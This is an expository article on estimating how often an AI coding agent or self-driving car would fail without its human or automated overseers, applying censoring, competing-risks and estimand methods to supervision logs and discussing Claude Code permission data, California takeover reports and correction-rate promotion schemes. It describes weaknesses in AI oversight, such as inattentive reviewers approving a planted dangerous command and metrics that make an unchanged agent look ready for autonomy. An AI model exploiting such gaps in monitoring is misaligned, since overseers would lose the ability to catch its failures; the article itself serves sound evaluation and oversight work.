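# Estimating an AI agent's unsupervised failure rate from supervised deployment data

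## What does the record of a supervised AI agent leave out?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. A coding agent, for example, edits files and runs commands. In this broad sense, a self-driving car is also an agent, since it steers and brakes. Companies usually give a new agent an overseer, a person or an automated check that watches the agent and can stop or correct it. An intervention is any act by which the overseer stops, blocks or takes over a run.

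Interventions prevent failures, so a company's logs contain fewer failures than the agent would have had alone. The observed failure rate is the number of failures under supervision divided by the number of supervised runs. The unsupervised failure rate is the rate at which the same agent would have failed on the same work if nobody had intervened, which the company would like to know, especially if it is considering removing the overseer. Estimating this rate from supervised records is a missing-data problem. Much of the theory comes from medical statistics, where patients sometimes drop out of a study for reasons related to their illness.

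### What the logs hold

Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, carries out a user's request through a series of tool calls, such as reading a file or running a test. In the mode that was the default until August 2026, it asks the user's permission before acting. According to *Monitoring*, Anthropic's guide to the agent's logs, each permission decision produces an entry with the name of the tool, the decision (accept or reject) and the source of the decision, which can be a stored rule, an automated hook or the user. If the call goes ahead, a second entry records its duration and whether it succeeded. A rejected call doesn't run, so it has no second entry. The log has no field for the user's reason, and it omits the command that the user refused unless somebody has switched on detailed logging in advance.

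The nearest equivalent for self-driving cars is the disengagement report. A safety driver sits at the wheel of a test car and takes over when something looks wrong, and from 2014 California required manufacturers to report these takeovers every year. For a car with a driver, the legal definition covered either a failure of the technology or a situation in which safe operation required the driver to take immediate control, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The definition did not cover what the car would have done next, which the self-driving company Waymo has tried to work out by simulation.

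Test cars in California covered more than 9 million miles in the year to 30 November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Nearly half of those miles were driverless. The department cautioned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, and it dropped them on 28 April 2026. Manufacturers now report takeovers that follow a system malfunction, along with hard braking, cars stuck in traffic lanes and total mileage. If a driver takes over out of unease, without a malfunction, the new figures seem to contain no record of it unless the car also braked hard.

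### Four kinds of run

The log shows whether a run failed or succeeded only if nobody interrupted it. When an overseer interrupts a run, the log doesn't show whether it would have failed (an averted failure) or succeeded (a needless intervention).

In a hypothetical example, a company's coding agent has done 10,000 runs under supervision. Overseers interrupted 400 of them, and an employee finished each of those jobs by hand. Of the other 9,600 runs, 24 failed. The log records all of this, so the observed failure rate is 24 in 10,000, or 0.24%. Without the interruptions, 120 of the 400 interrupted runs would also have failed, but nobody at the company can see that.

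| | Failed, or would have | Succeeded, or would have | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted | 120 (hidden) | 280 (hidden) | 400 |
| Uninterrupted | 24 | 9,576 | 9,600 |
| All runs | 144 (hidden) | 9,856 (hidden) | 10,000 |

Left alone, the agent would have failed 144 times, so its unsupervised failure rate is 1.44%, six times the observed rate. The overseers' catch rate, the share of would-be failures that they stop in time, is 120 out of 144, or 83%. This differs from the share of interventions that were needed, which is 120 out of 400, or 30%. Overseers who interrupted every run would have a catch rate of 100%, but nearly all their interventions would be needless.

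If only 12 of the interrupted runs had been heading for failure, rather than 120, the unsupervised rate would be 0.36% and the log would be identical. The observed rate can also change while the agent stays the same. If the overseers grow more watchful and catch 132 of the 144 would-be failures, the observed rate halves to 0.12%, and a manager reading the monthly figures might well conclude that the agent has improved.

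### How people supervise coding agents

People interrupt agents for many reasons, so not every intervention averted a failure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. Some come from Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions. The rest come from thousands of customers who use Anthropic's models through its public API. There the company sees individual tool calls that it cannot reliably join into sessions, so it cannot count runs. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the interactions, so they had Claude, Anthropic's own model, classify them.

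In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 19%, the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements, and none of these reasons implies that the agent was about to fail. It is harder to tell what would have happened when users supplied context or corrections, because an agent that lacks context may go on to fail or may find what it needs later. The published list covers only common reasons, so about a third of the interruptions are unexplained.

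A needless intervention can also turn a success into a failure. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that where agents usually succeed, most of the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the run was often already on course. The paper gives a rule for when intervention is worthwhile. Let p be the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that intervention rescues, and d the share of succeeding runs that it spoils. Intervention then rescues pr of all runs and spoils (1 − p)d of them, so it helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). Since p is the unsupervised failure rate, a company needs that missing number even to decide whether its overseers are doing any good. The paper recommends estimating it from a pilot of perhaps 50 to 100 tasks, comparing outcomes with the intervention switched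 on and off.

Supervision also varies with the user's experience. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approve, a setting in which the agent acts without asking. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.) Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, though it acknowledges that experienced users may simply bring harder tasks. Under either explanation, the same agent's record would differ between new and experienced users.

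Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. An improving agent would produce that pattern, but it might also appear if staff had learned to give the agent better instructions.

Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced per-action approval as the default on several Claude Code plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. A run logged as a success may therefore have succeeded only because the check blocked an action, and an analyst who looks only at how runs ended will miss this.

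When a log shows few interventions, the agent may be reliable, or the user may have stopped checking its requests. Users approved permission prompts almost automatically, accepting 97% of them, although they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains that users are trying to get a job done and supervise the agent at the same time, and after enough prompts they stop paying close attention to them. In one experiment, most testers let a planted dangerous command through.

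### Censoring

Statisticians call the 400 interrupted runs censored, which means that observation ended before the event of interest had happened or could be ruled out. The term is from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until something happens. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) list the ways censoring arises in cancer research: the study closes before the patient has relapsed or died, the researchers lose touch with the patient, or another event makes further follow-up impossible. For an agent, the event of interest is a failure, and an intervention ends the observation.

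Survival analysis works largely with the hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. A run that has gone 30 minutes without trouble has a hazard at minute 30, and it may be higher or lower than the hazard at minute 1. (Which way it tends to go for AI agents is unsettled, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success against task length cannot settle it by themselves.)

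Whether censoring biases an estimate depends on why observation stopped. Suppose the company randomly gives some runs a limit of 30 minutes and others a limit of 60. The runs stopped by the 30-minute limit were no more likely to be in trouble than the runs that continued, so an analyst can use the runs that continued to estimate what the stopped runs would have done over the next half hour. Now suppose an overseer stops a run at minute 30 because the agent has started deleting files it was supposed to keep. That run's hazard seems to have jumped, while other runs continued partly because they looked safe, so the analyst can't rely on them to estimate what the stopped run would have done. This is informative censoring, meaning that the timing of the censoring is related to when the event would have happened. Clark and colleagues give the medical example of a patient who withdraws from a trial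 because of a worsening condition, and they warn that standard methods are not valid for such data.

In the invented company, assuming that interruptions are unrelated to failure leads to a large error. Uninterrupted runs fail at a rate of 24 in 9,600, or 0.25%. An analyst who applied that rate to the 400 interrupted runs would count one averted failure and estimate 25 failures in 10,000 runs, or 0.25%. The true figure is 1.44%, because 30% of the interrupted runs would have failed without intervention, 120 times the rate for the others. One would hope for a difference like this, since competent overseers interrupt the runs that are likely to fail.

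When failures are rare, a small set of interrupted runs can contain most of them. Clark and colleagues say that the bias is likely to be very small when a study loses few patients, but this does not apply to a fairly reliable agent. Overseers interrupted only 4% of the runs, but those 400 interruptions far outnumber the 24 failures. In one of the cancer studies that Clark and colleagues use as an illustration, 550 of 825 patients died, so a handful of lost patients could hardly have changed the result.

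The company also cannot tell from the log whether its censoring is informative. Krstajic (2017), in *How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?*, distinguishes patients who have had no event by a fixed closing date from patients who drop out. If patients enter a study at random times, a fixed closing date gives a reason to think that the censoring is unrelated to the illness. Dropout gives no such reason, and Krstajic cites a 1975 theorem by Arthur Peterson that the observations contain no information on whether the time of censoring and the time of failure are independent. Krstajic also complains that most published data sets do not separate the dropouts from the patients who reached the closing date. This omission is easy to fix for an agent by adding a log field that records whether a time limit or an overseer ended the run.

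### Decisions that rest on the record

Regulators and companies use supervised experience to decide when supervision can end. According to the California State Assembly, the state's new rules require the maker of an ordinary self-driving car to complete 50,000 test miles with a driver before it can get a permit to test without one. The requirement for a heavy truck is 500,000 miles. The mileage alone does not show how the vehicle would have performed over those miles without a driver.

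For AI agents, an international meeting of safety researchers in Singapore in May 2026 led to similar advice that developers should use data on an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. This is reasonable if the data are informative about unsupervised performance. But the advice can mislead a developer who relies on the observed failure rate, because good overseers lower that rate and so make themselves look less necessary. The invented company, having seen 24 failures in 10,000 runs, could remove its overseers and then see 144 in the next 10,000.

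## Which failure rate is being estimated?

People use "the agent's failure rate" for several different quantities. In the invented company's log, these range from 0.24% to 4.24%, so the company has to decide which one it wants to estimate before choosing a method.

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Suppose a patient in a trial of a new painkiller is still in severe pain on the third day, and a doctor gives her morphine. Doctors call this rescue medication, and they cannot ethically withhold it. Her pain score on the seventh day then reflects both drugs, and nobody can observe what the new painkiller would have done alone. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators, defines two terms for such cases in its guideline *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). An estimand is a precise description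 of the quantity a study aims to estimate. An intercurrent event is something that happens after treatment starts and either changes what later measurements mean or prevents them. An intervention in an agent's run fits this definition, since a job that an employee finished by hand reveals little about how the agent would have finished it.

Sometimes an outcome is missing only because observation stopped. In ICH's example, a cancer patient who switches treatment has had an intercurrent event, while a patient whose trial ended before anyone could observe the outcome has missing data. Likewise, if an agent's run was still going when the company exported its log, the run's outcome is missing, and this doesn't affect the choice of what to estimate.

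### Five rates from one log

ICH describes five strategies for dealing with an intercurrent event, and each leads to a different failure rate for the agent.

Under the composite strategy, the event counts as a bad outcome. A trial might count a patient who stops taking a drug because of its side effects as a treatment failure. If the company counts every intervention as a failure, it gets 400 + 24 = 424 failures in 10,000 runs, or 4.24%. This figure is sensible if the company wants to know how often the agent fails to finish a job without help. But it overestimates how often the agent would do damage if left alone, because it includes the 280 needless interventions.

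The while-on-treatment strategy counts only what happens before the event, so the company would count failures up to the moment of intervention. This gives 24 in 10,000, or 0.24%, the same as the observed failure rate. Researchers use this strategy to measure the risk of a side effect while patients are taking a drug. ICH recommends publishing the timing of the events alongside such a figure. Timing matters because almost any agent would have a very low while-on-treatment failure rate if an overseer stopped every run after a minute.

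The hypothetical strategy is the one that matches the unsupervised failure rate. The analyst imagines a scenario without the event and estimates what the outcome would have been. In the invented company, the rate is 144 in 10,000, or 1.44%, but calculating it requires the 120 averted failures, which the log does not contain.

Under the treatment-policy strategy, the analyst uses the final outcome whether or not the event occurred. The company would count every job that ended badly, whoever finished it. If employees failed at 10 of the 400 jobs they took over, 34 jobs in 10,000 went wrong, or 0.34%. The principal-stratum strategy covers only cases in which the event would occur, or only cases in which it would not. The failure rate is 24 in 9,600, or 0.25%, among runs that these overseers would leave alone, and 30% among runs that they would interrupt.

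| Strategy | What the company counts | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | Failures and all interventions | 424 in 10,000 | 4.24% |
| While on treatment | Failures before any intervention | 24 in 10,000 | 0.24% |
| Hypothetical | Failures if nobody had intervened | 144 in 10,000 (120 hidden) | 1.44% |
| Treatment policy | Jobs that ended badly, whoever finished them | 34 in 10,000 | 0.34% |
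| Principal stratum | Failures among runs that overseers would leave alone | 24 in 9,600 | 0.25% |

Only the hypothetical rate requires information that the company could not have collected during normal operations, so it is tempting to report one of the other rates under its name. ICH tells researchers to choose the question first, rather than basing it on the available data or the method of analysis. If researchers cannot agree on a reliable way to estimate the more relevant quantity, ICH suggests relying on a treatment-policy estimate, but also publishing an estimate of the more relevant quantity, with its limitations.

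### What "without the intervention" means

A hypothetical rate is only as clear as the scenario behind it. ICH warns that "if the patient does not take additional medication" is ambiguous, because the medication could have been unavailable or the patient could have been well enough not to need it. "If the overseer does not intervene" is ambiguous in the same way. If it means that no overseer was there to help, the company's rate is 1.44%. If it means that the 400 runs had given nobody cause for concern, and so resembled the other 9,600, the rate is 0.25%. An analyst who treats interruptions as unrelated to failure is in effect estimating the second rate.

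Some scenarios are hardly worth estimating. A regulator may want to know how patients would have fared if rescue medication had been unavailable. It is less clear why anyone would want to know how patients who stopped a drug because of its side effects would have fared if they had kept taking it, unless someone can explain how they could have done so. Interruptions of coding agents raise the same difficulty. Some of the Claude Code users Anthropic studied interrupted the agent because they had changed their requirements. Without the interruption, the agent would have completed work the user no longer wanted. More data can't settle whether that counts as a failure, because the answer depends on how the company defines failure.

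The company can treat different kinds of intervention differently. ICH allows different strategies for different events within one study, provided that researchers record the reason, size or timing that distinguishes them. The company could apply the hypothetical strategy to takeovers that followed a suspected error, and set aside runs that ended because the user already had what they needed. It would need to record the overseer's reason in each case, and Claude Code's standard log has no field for this.

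### Runs, hours and miles

The 1.44% is a rate per run, and a run can be any length. Suppose uninterrupted runs average 30 minutes, and the 400 runs that overseers stop average 15 minutes but would also have averaged 30 if left alone. The log then covers 4,900 hours and 24 failures, or 4.9 failures per 1,000 hours. Without supervision, there would have been 144 failures in 5,000 hours, or 28.8 per 1,000 hours.

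The choice matters most when job length changes. If the company starts giving the agent two-hour jobs and the hazard stays constant, the unsupervised failure rate per run rises from 1.44% to 1 − (1 − 0.0144)⁴, or about 5.6%, while the rate per hour stays about the same. If the hazard falls as a run goes on, the increase is smaller. Applying a rate from half-hour runs to longer ones therefore requires some knowledge of the hazard. Failure rates for cars are usually given per mile, which has a similar weakness because a car can spend a long time at a busy junction and cover hardly any distance.

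The unit should also match the claim the company wants to make. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes READY, Scale AI's framework for deciding whether an organisation can rely on an agent for a given kind of work. It counts repeated attempts at the same task as one case, and it keeps cases from the same patient, customer or site together. If the 10,000 runs were five attempts at each of 2,000 tasks, the company would have evidence about 2,000 tasks.

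An analyst can count either runs that contain a failure or the failures themselves. If 48 of the 144 failing runs would have contained two failures each and the rest one, the unsupervised agent would have produced 192 failures, or 1.92 per 100 runs. Supervision tends to hide the later failures in a run completely, because the agent cannot make a second mistake once an employee has taken over.

### Which failures count

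A misnamed variable and a deleted customer database are both failures, but a company may care only about the second. How severe a failure must be to count can change how far the observed rate falls below the unsupervised rate. Suppose that 2 of the company's 24 observed failures were severe, and that 30 of the 120 averted failures would have been severe, because overseers watch most closely when the stakes are high. The observed rate of severe failure is then 0.02% and the unsupervised rate is 0.32%, which is 16 times as high, compared with six times for failures of all kinds.

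In READY, the organisation must define success before testing. Chatrath and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that audits hospital records, for instance to decide whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. In their main analysis, a run succeeds if the agent reaches the correct verdict. Under a stricter definition, the agent must also avoid serious procedural errors, so an agent that guessed correctly without checking the right evidence could fail. For work in which some failures are much worse than others, they suggest adding a limit on the probability of a severe event, or on the average loss in the worst few percent of cases.

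### Skipping one intervention or removing the overseer

When an overseer misses one chance to intervene, the agent is still working in a codebase that overseers have kept in good order until then. If the company removes the overseers permanently, the agent will increasingly work on top of its own uncorrected errors. For example, a faulty function that nobody removed in March may cause another run to fail in April.

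The 1.44% rate applies to 10,000 runs that each start from the state left by supervised work. To see how much difference this could make, suppose that each uncorrected failure causes an average of 0.2 further failures in later runs, and that each of those causes another 0.2. The 120 failures that overseers used to avert would then lead to 120 × (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + …) = 30 more. The existing figures already include the after-effects of the 24 failures that overseers missed. The total would therefore be 174 failures, or 1.74%. If each failure caused an average of 0.5 others, the total would be 264, or 2.64%.

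Neither figure accounts for changes in the agent or its tasks after supervision ends, which are a separate problem. The carry-over arises even without such changes. It should be small for an agent that answers unrelated questions, but it could be large for one that maintains a single codebase for months.

### The agent and the overseer together

A company that intends to keep its overseers may not need the unsupervised rate. It needs to know how often the agent and overseers together get the work right, which READY measures. Chatrath and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a randomly chosen case ends in success under a particular oversight policy, meaning a rule for when humans step in. They describe reliability as a property of the combined system.

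In the simplest version, the agent finishes a case and the policy then either accepts the result or sends it to a human. Let c be the share of cases that the policy accepts, a the success rate among those, and h the success rate of the humans on the rest. Reliability is then

R = ca + (1 − c)h.

The same arithmetic applies to the invented company. Its overseers left 96% of runs alone, 99.75% of those succeeded, and employees succeeded in 390 of the 400 jobs they took over, or 97.5%. The combined reliability is 0.96 × 0.9975 + 0.04 × 0.975 = 99.66%, which corresponds to the treatment-policy failure rate of 0.34%. Calculating the agent's own reliability requires replacing the employees' 97.5% with the agent's success rate on the same 400 runs, which is 70% but is missing from the log. The result is 98.56%, or a failure rate of 1.44%.

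The combined reliability of an agent and its reviewers can therefore be high even when the agent is mediocre. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 hospital audits. Each system stated its confidence in its verdict, and cases below a confidence threshold went to a clinician, whom they assumed to be right 90% of the time. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, with a target combined reliability of 76%, and tested it on the other half. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 70.9% of cases on its own, but it used only five confidence levels, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to the clinician. The resulting combined reliability of 90% was simply the clinician's assumed accuracy.

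The unsupervised rate alone is not enough to predict the combined rate either. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy without review, 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. This difference matters to a company that keeps its overseers, but the accuracy figures are more relevant if it plans to remove them.

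These experiments could measure both quantities because the clinician would have stepped in only after the agent finished. Chatrath and colleagues call such oversight trajectory-invariant because a different review rule changes who handles the result but not what the agent did. They could therefore run each agent once and apply many review rules to the saved results. Approvals, corrections and takeovers during a run are trajectory-dependent, since they change what the agent sees and does next. To learn how a different policy for these interventions would perform, the evaluator has to run the agent under that policy or simulate it.

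The distinction matters just as much for estimating the unsupervised rate. If the invented company's overseers had waited until each run was over and then rejected 400 finished results, the company could have graded those results and found the 120 failures. But the overseers stepped in during the runs, so the company has no unsupervised outcomes to grade. Sometimes overseers have to step in early, such as when an agent is about to delete data that nobody can restore. But when an action is easy to undo, or the agent is working in a copy of the codebase, the company could let the run finish before anybody corrects it and record the unsupervised outcome.

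### California's takeover reports

California's disengagement reports effectively counted interventions. In April 2025, a year before dropping the reports, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed expanding them. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) called for monthly instead of annual reports, covering almost every takeover except those in a planned test or at the edge of the car's permitted area. Manufacturers would have had to report a takeover even if they later concluded from a simulation that it was unnecessary.

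The manufacturers objected that drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons, and that takeovers were less closely connected to safety than the other measures under discussion. The department accepted the argument and abolished the reports instead. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and the new ones should reflect a car's actual performance, not the company's operating decisions or caution.

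Under the new rules, a manufacturer must report a malfunction if it stops the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving and leads the test driver to take over. Immobilisations, when a car gets stuck, count only in driverless testing. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. California DMV explains that the department narrowed this definition from its first proposal to avoid counting harmless manoeuvres that might show the car responding well.

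The manufacturers had a point, because a rate based on all takeovers is a composite rate, which a cautious driver makes worse without any change in the car. But the new figures largely omit takeovers without a malfunction, and these probably include some averted failures, such as when a car misjudges a gap in the traffic while all its components are working. The braking figures are while-on-treatment figures. They cover only braking in autonomous mode, so watchful drivers will improve them by taking over just before the car brakes hard. Immobilisation figures may have a similar gap. California DMV noted in 2025 that remote assistants resolve many of these stops, and it planned to use the cases in which somebody had to retrieve the car.

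The 2025 proposal would have been more useful than either the old rules or the new ones for estimating how the cars would have driven alone. An analyst with a full list of takeovers can at least try to separate those that averted a failure from those that were unnecessary.

### Promotion by correction rate

Some developers want to use intervention counts to decide when an agent no longer needs supervision. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. The agent first observes, then writes drafts that a human reviews in full, then produces outputs that a human must approve before they take effect, and finally works independently, with a human stepping in only for exceptions.

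Promotion depends largely on the correction rate. For a window W of consecutive outputs, this is

ρ(W) = (number of outputs in W that a human corrected) / (number of outputs in W).

After the initial observation stage, an agent moves up if its correction rate is below a fixed limit and is also lower than it was three windows earlier. If the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, a large enough share of the outputs must also pass it, and a human must authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic when the correction rate rises above another limit, or when the work looks too unlike what the agent has seen before. (Taken literally, the requirement of a falling rate would block an agent that never needed a correction, since zero cannot fall.)

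A wrong output that nobody corrects counts in the agent's favour. Weber and Taneja concede that a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. The invented company's correction rate is 4%, if every intervention counts as a correction. Suppose its overseers lose interest and intervene in only 200 runs per 10,000, catching 60 would-be failures instead of 120. The correction rate falls to 2%, so the unchanged agent would qualify for promotion under a 3% limit, even though the number of failures that get through rises from 24 to 84.

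Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring the reviewers through periodic checks with planted errors. But their promotion formula does not account for the reviewers' attention, so an organisation could follow it exactly and still promote an agent because tired reviewers missed its errors. The pilot does not test the formula. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another language model scored the answers.

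The correction rate becomes even harder to interpret after promotion. At the highest level, humans look at the agent's work only when an exception arises, so they will make fewer corrections even if the agent makes just as many mistakes. The automatic demotion rule depends partly on those corrections. Unless humans keep checking a sample of ordinary outputs, the remaining safeguard is automated monitoring, and the organisation needs to know how many failures that monitoring misses.

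## What can the records show without knowing why overseers stepped in?

Suppose the company's log records when each run started and ended, and whether it ended in failure, intervention or normal completion, but not why overseers stepped in. For each run, let X be the time at which the agent would fail if left alone, and Z the time at which the overseer would step in if the agent had not already failed. The log shows only the earlier of the two, and which one it was. If an overseer stops a run at minute 12, then Z is 12, and X could be minute 13, minute 25 or never. For a 30-minute job, the unsupervised failure rate is the probability that X is 30 minutes or less.

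Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks, because either of two events can end the observation. Engineers face the same problem when a maintenance crew replaces a part before it breaks. Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, points out that it is clearly unreasonable to treat the time of maintenance as unrelated to the time of failure, since the crew probably knows something about the part's condition and uses that knowledge to prevent failures. The same reasoning applies to an overseer watching an agent.

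### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

The usual way to estimate survival when some observations stop early is a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. At each recorded failure, the analyst works out what share of the runs still going got past that moment, and multiplies these shares together:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃) × …

S(t) is the estimated probability that a run gets past time t without failing. The product covers every recorded failure time up to t. dᵢ is the number of failures at the i-th of these times, and nᵢ is the number of runs still going just before it.

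In one example, ten runs are each planned to last 30 minutes. One fails at minute 8, overseers stop three between minutes 10 and 15, another fails at minute 20, and the other five finish. Nine of the ten runs get past minute 8. Six are still going at minute 20, and five of them get past it. The estimated probability of running for 30 minutes without failing is S(30) = 9/10 × 5/6 = 0.75, so the estimated failure rate is 25%.

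Counting only the recorded failures would give 20%. The estimate is higher because the method in effect gives each of the three interrupted runs a one-in-six chance of failing later, the same chance as the runs still going at minute 20. This adds half a failure to the two on record.

With enough runs, the method gives the right answer if the time at which a run would fail (X) is independent of the time at which an overseer would stop it (Z), which makes the censoring uninformative. If overseers stop the runs that are closest to failing, the estimated failure rate is too low. In the extreme case, all three interrupted runs would have failed within minutes, and the true failure rate is 50%.

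Suppose each of the company's 10,000 runs takes 30 minutes, all 400 interventions came at minute 15, and 12 of the 24 recorded failures came before then and 12 after. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival is then 9,988/10,000 × 9,576/9,588, which gives a failure rate of 0.245%, compared with a true rate of 1.44%.

Some statisticians have found the bias less worrying. In *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, Slud and Rubinstein (1983) calculated the bias for a hypothetical population of five equally large groups with death rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Members of each group left the study at twice their group's death rate, so people at high risk also tended to leave early. When true survival was 20%, the Kaplan–Meier estimate was 31%. But two-thirds of the people left before dying, and across many such examples Slud and Rubinstein saw significant errors only when censoring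 was heavy and closely tied to the risk of death.

This reassurance, like the similar one from Clark and colleagues, does not apply to rare failures. The company overestimates survival by only 1.2 percentage points but underestimates the failure rate by a factor of six.

The estimator works well for agents when nobody intervenes. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) used it in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* on 84,540 runs of a task modelled on the marshmallow test, in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. Each run was observed until the agent took the small reward or reached step 20. Because this limit was the same for every run, it could not depend on how a run was going.

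### Why the log cannot test for independence

We cannot tell from the log whether X and Z are independent, as Krstajic pointed out for medical data. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that however closely X and Z are related, some independent pair of times, X* and Z*, would produce exactly the same records.

The proof shows how to construct the independent pair. Suppose the log is so large that sampling error doesn't matter. Let G(t) be the share of runs still going at time t. Let f(t) be the rate at which failures appear in the log at time t, as a share of all runs per minute, and let g(t) be the same rate for interventions. Dividing by the share of runs still going gives two recorded hazards:

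a(t) = f(t)/G(t) for failures, and b(t) = g(t)/G(t) for interventions.

Now imagine a computer that draws a failure time X* with hazard a(t) and, separately, an intervention time Z* with hazard b(t). The draws are independent by design. The computer records the earlier time and its type, as the log does. The probability that neither event has happened by time t is

exp(−∫₀ᵗ [a(s) + b(s)] ds).

In the real log, G(t) falls at the rate f(t) + g(t), because until the job is finished, runs end only through failure or intervention. So a(t) + b(t) is the proportional rate at which G(t) falls, and the expression above equals G(t). The computer therefore has the same share of runs still going as the log at every moment. It records failures at the rate a(t)G(t) = f(t) and interventions at the rate b(t)G(t) = g(t), so the two sets of records match.

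The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the distribution of X*. This matches the distribution of X only if the real failure and intervention times are independent, or if their dependence does not distort the hazard. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, plus the stated assumptions, would fix it to one value. The unsupervised failure rate is not identified from this log alone.

Tsiatis gives an example in which the probability that failure time X exceeds x and intervention time Z exceeds z is exp(−0.1x − 0.2z − 0.02xz). Setting z to zero gives the true survival curve for X, exp(−0.1x), which is 37% at time 10. The recorded failure hazard is 0.1 + 0.02t, so an analyst who assumed independence would calculate exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²), or 14% at time 10. This estimate is too pessimistic because long failure times go with short intervention times, the opposite of what one expects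 from competent overseers. The independent model would fit the records perfectly whether the two times were positively or negatively related. Researchers often took comfort in such a fit, and Tsiatis warned against doing so.

### Peterson's bounds

The log can rule out some values of the unsupervised failure rate, but it cannot determine the rate exactly. In 1976, Arthur Peterson, whose theorem Krstajic cites, published bounds on the rate, which are the lowest and highest values compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. His bounds require no assumption about why overseers step in.

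Every failure recorded by time t would also have happened by time t without supervision. The unsupervised failure rate is therefore at least the recorded one. And if the agent would have failed by time t, the log must show either that failure or an earlier intervention. So

P(recorded failure by t) ≤ P(X ≤ t) ≤ P(recorded failure or intervention by t).

The true failure rate equals the lower bound if none of the interrupted runs would have failed by t, and the upper bound if all of them would have. For the company, the bounds are 24 and 424 failures in 10,000 runs, or 0.24% and 4.24%.

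The width of the range equals the share of runs that overseers interrupted, here 4 percentage points. Collecting more runs would narrow it only if overseers interrupted a smaller share of them. Relative to its lower bound, the range is much wider for severe failures. The log contains two severe failures, and any of the 400 interrupted runs might have contained another, so the bounds are 0.02% and 4.02%. The upper bound is 201 times the lower one.

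*A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1997) works out exactly which failure curves are compatible with a log. A curve must stay between Peterson's bounds, and the gap between it and the lower bound must never shrink, because the number of interrupted runs that would have failed by time t cannot fall as t increases. A curve on which 60 of the interrupted runs would have failed by minute 20 but only 40 by minute 25 is impossible, even if it stays within the bounds. This requirement doesn't narrow the range for the company's failure rate at minute 30, but it helps when the analyst also assumes something about the shape of the curve.

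Suppose that recorded failures and interventions both have a constant hazard, and that the agent's unsupervised hazard would be constant too. The company's log has 24 failures and 400 interventions in 4,900 hours, or 4.9 and 81.6 per 1,000 hours. Bedford and Meilijson show that the unsupervised rate must then be at least 4.9 and less than 86.5 per 1,000 hours. It cannot be below 4.9 because overseers have not had time to hide any failures at the start of a run, and a constant hazard stays at its starting level. The true rate is 28.8. As Lindqvist points out, assuming independence gives the most optimistic value possible, which here is 4.9.

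A log can therefore rule out some of a developer's claims. Ignoring sampling error, this log is incompatible with a constant unsupervised rate of 2 failures per 1,000 hours, but it is compatible with a rate of 5 or 80.

### Limiting how different the interrupted runs can be

Peterson's upper bound assumes that every intervention averted a failure, and few people would believe that of real overseers. Slud and Rubinstein narrow the range with an assumption about how much riskier the interrupted runs were. At each time t, consider the runs that would have got that far without failing. Some of them have already had an intervention and some haven't. Slud and Rubinstein define

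ρ(t) = (hazard at t for runs interrupted earlier, had they continued) / (hazard at t for runs still under observation).

If the analyst knows ρ(t), they can determine the unsupervised failure rate from the log. The result is the Kaplan–Meier estimate when ρ is 1 throughout and Peterson's lower bound when ρ is zero. It approaches Peterson's upper bound as ρ grows without limit.

In the ten-run example, one of the six runs still going fails at minute 20, so the odds of failing are 1 to 5. Each of the three interrupted runs would have had odds of ρ to 5. If ρ is 3, each had a 3/8 chance of failing, which adds 1.125 expected failures to the two on record and gives a failure rate of 31%. If ρ is 10, each had a 2/3 chance, and the rate is 40%.

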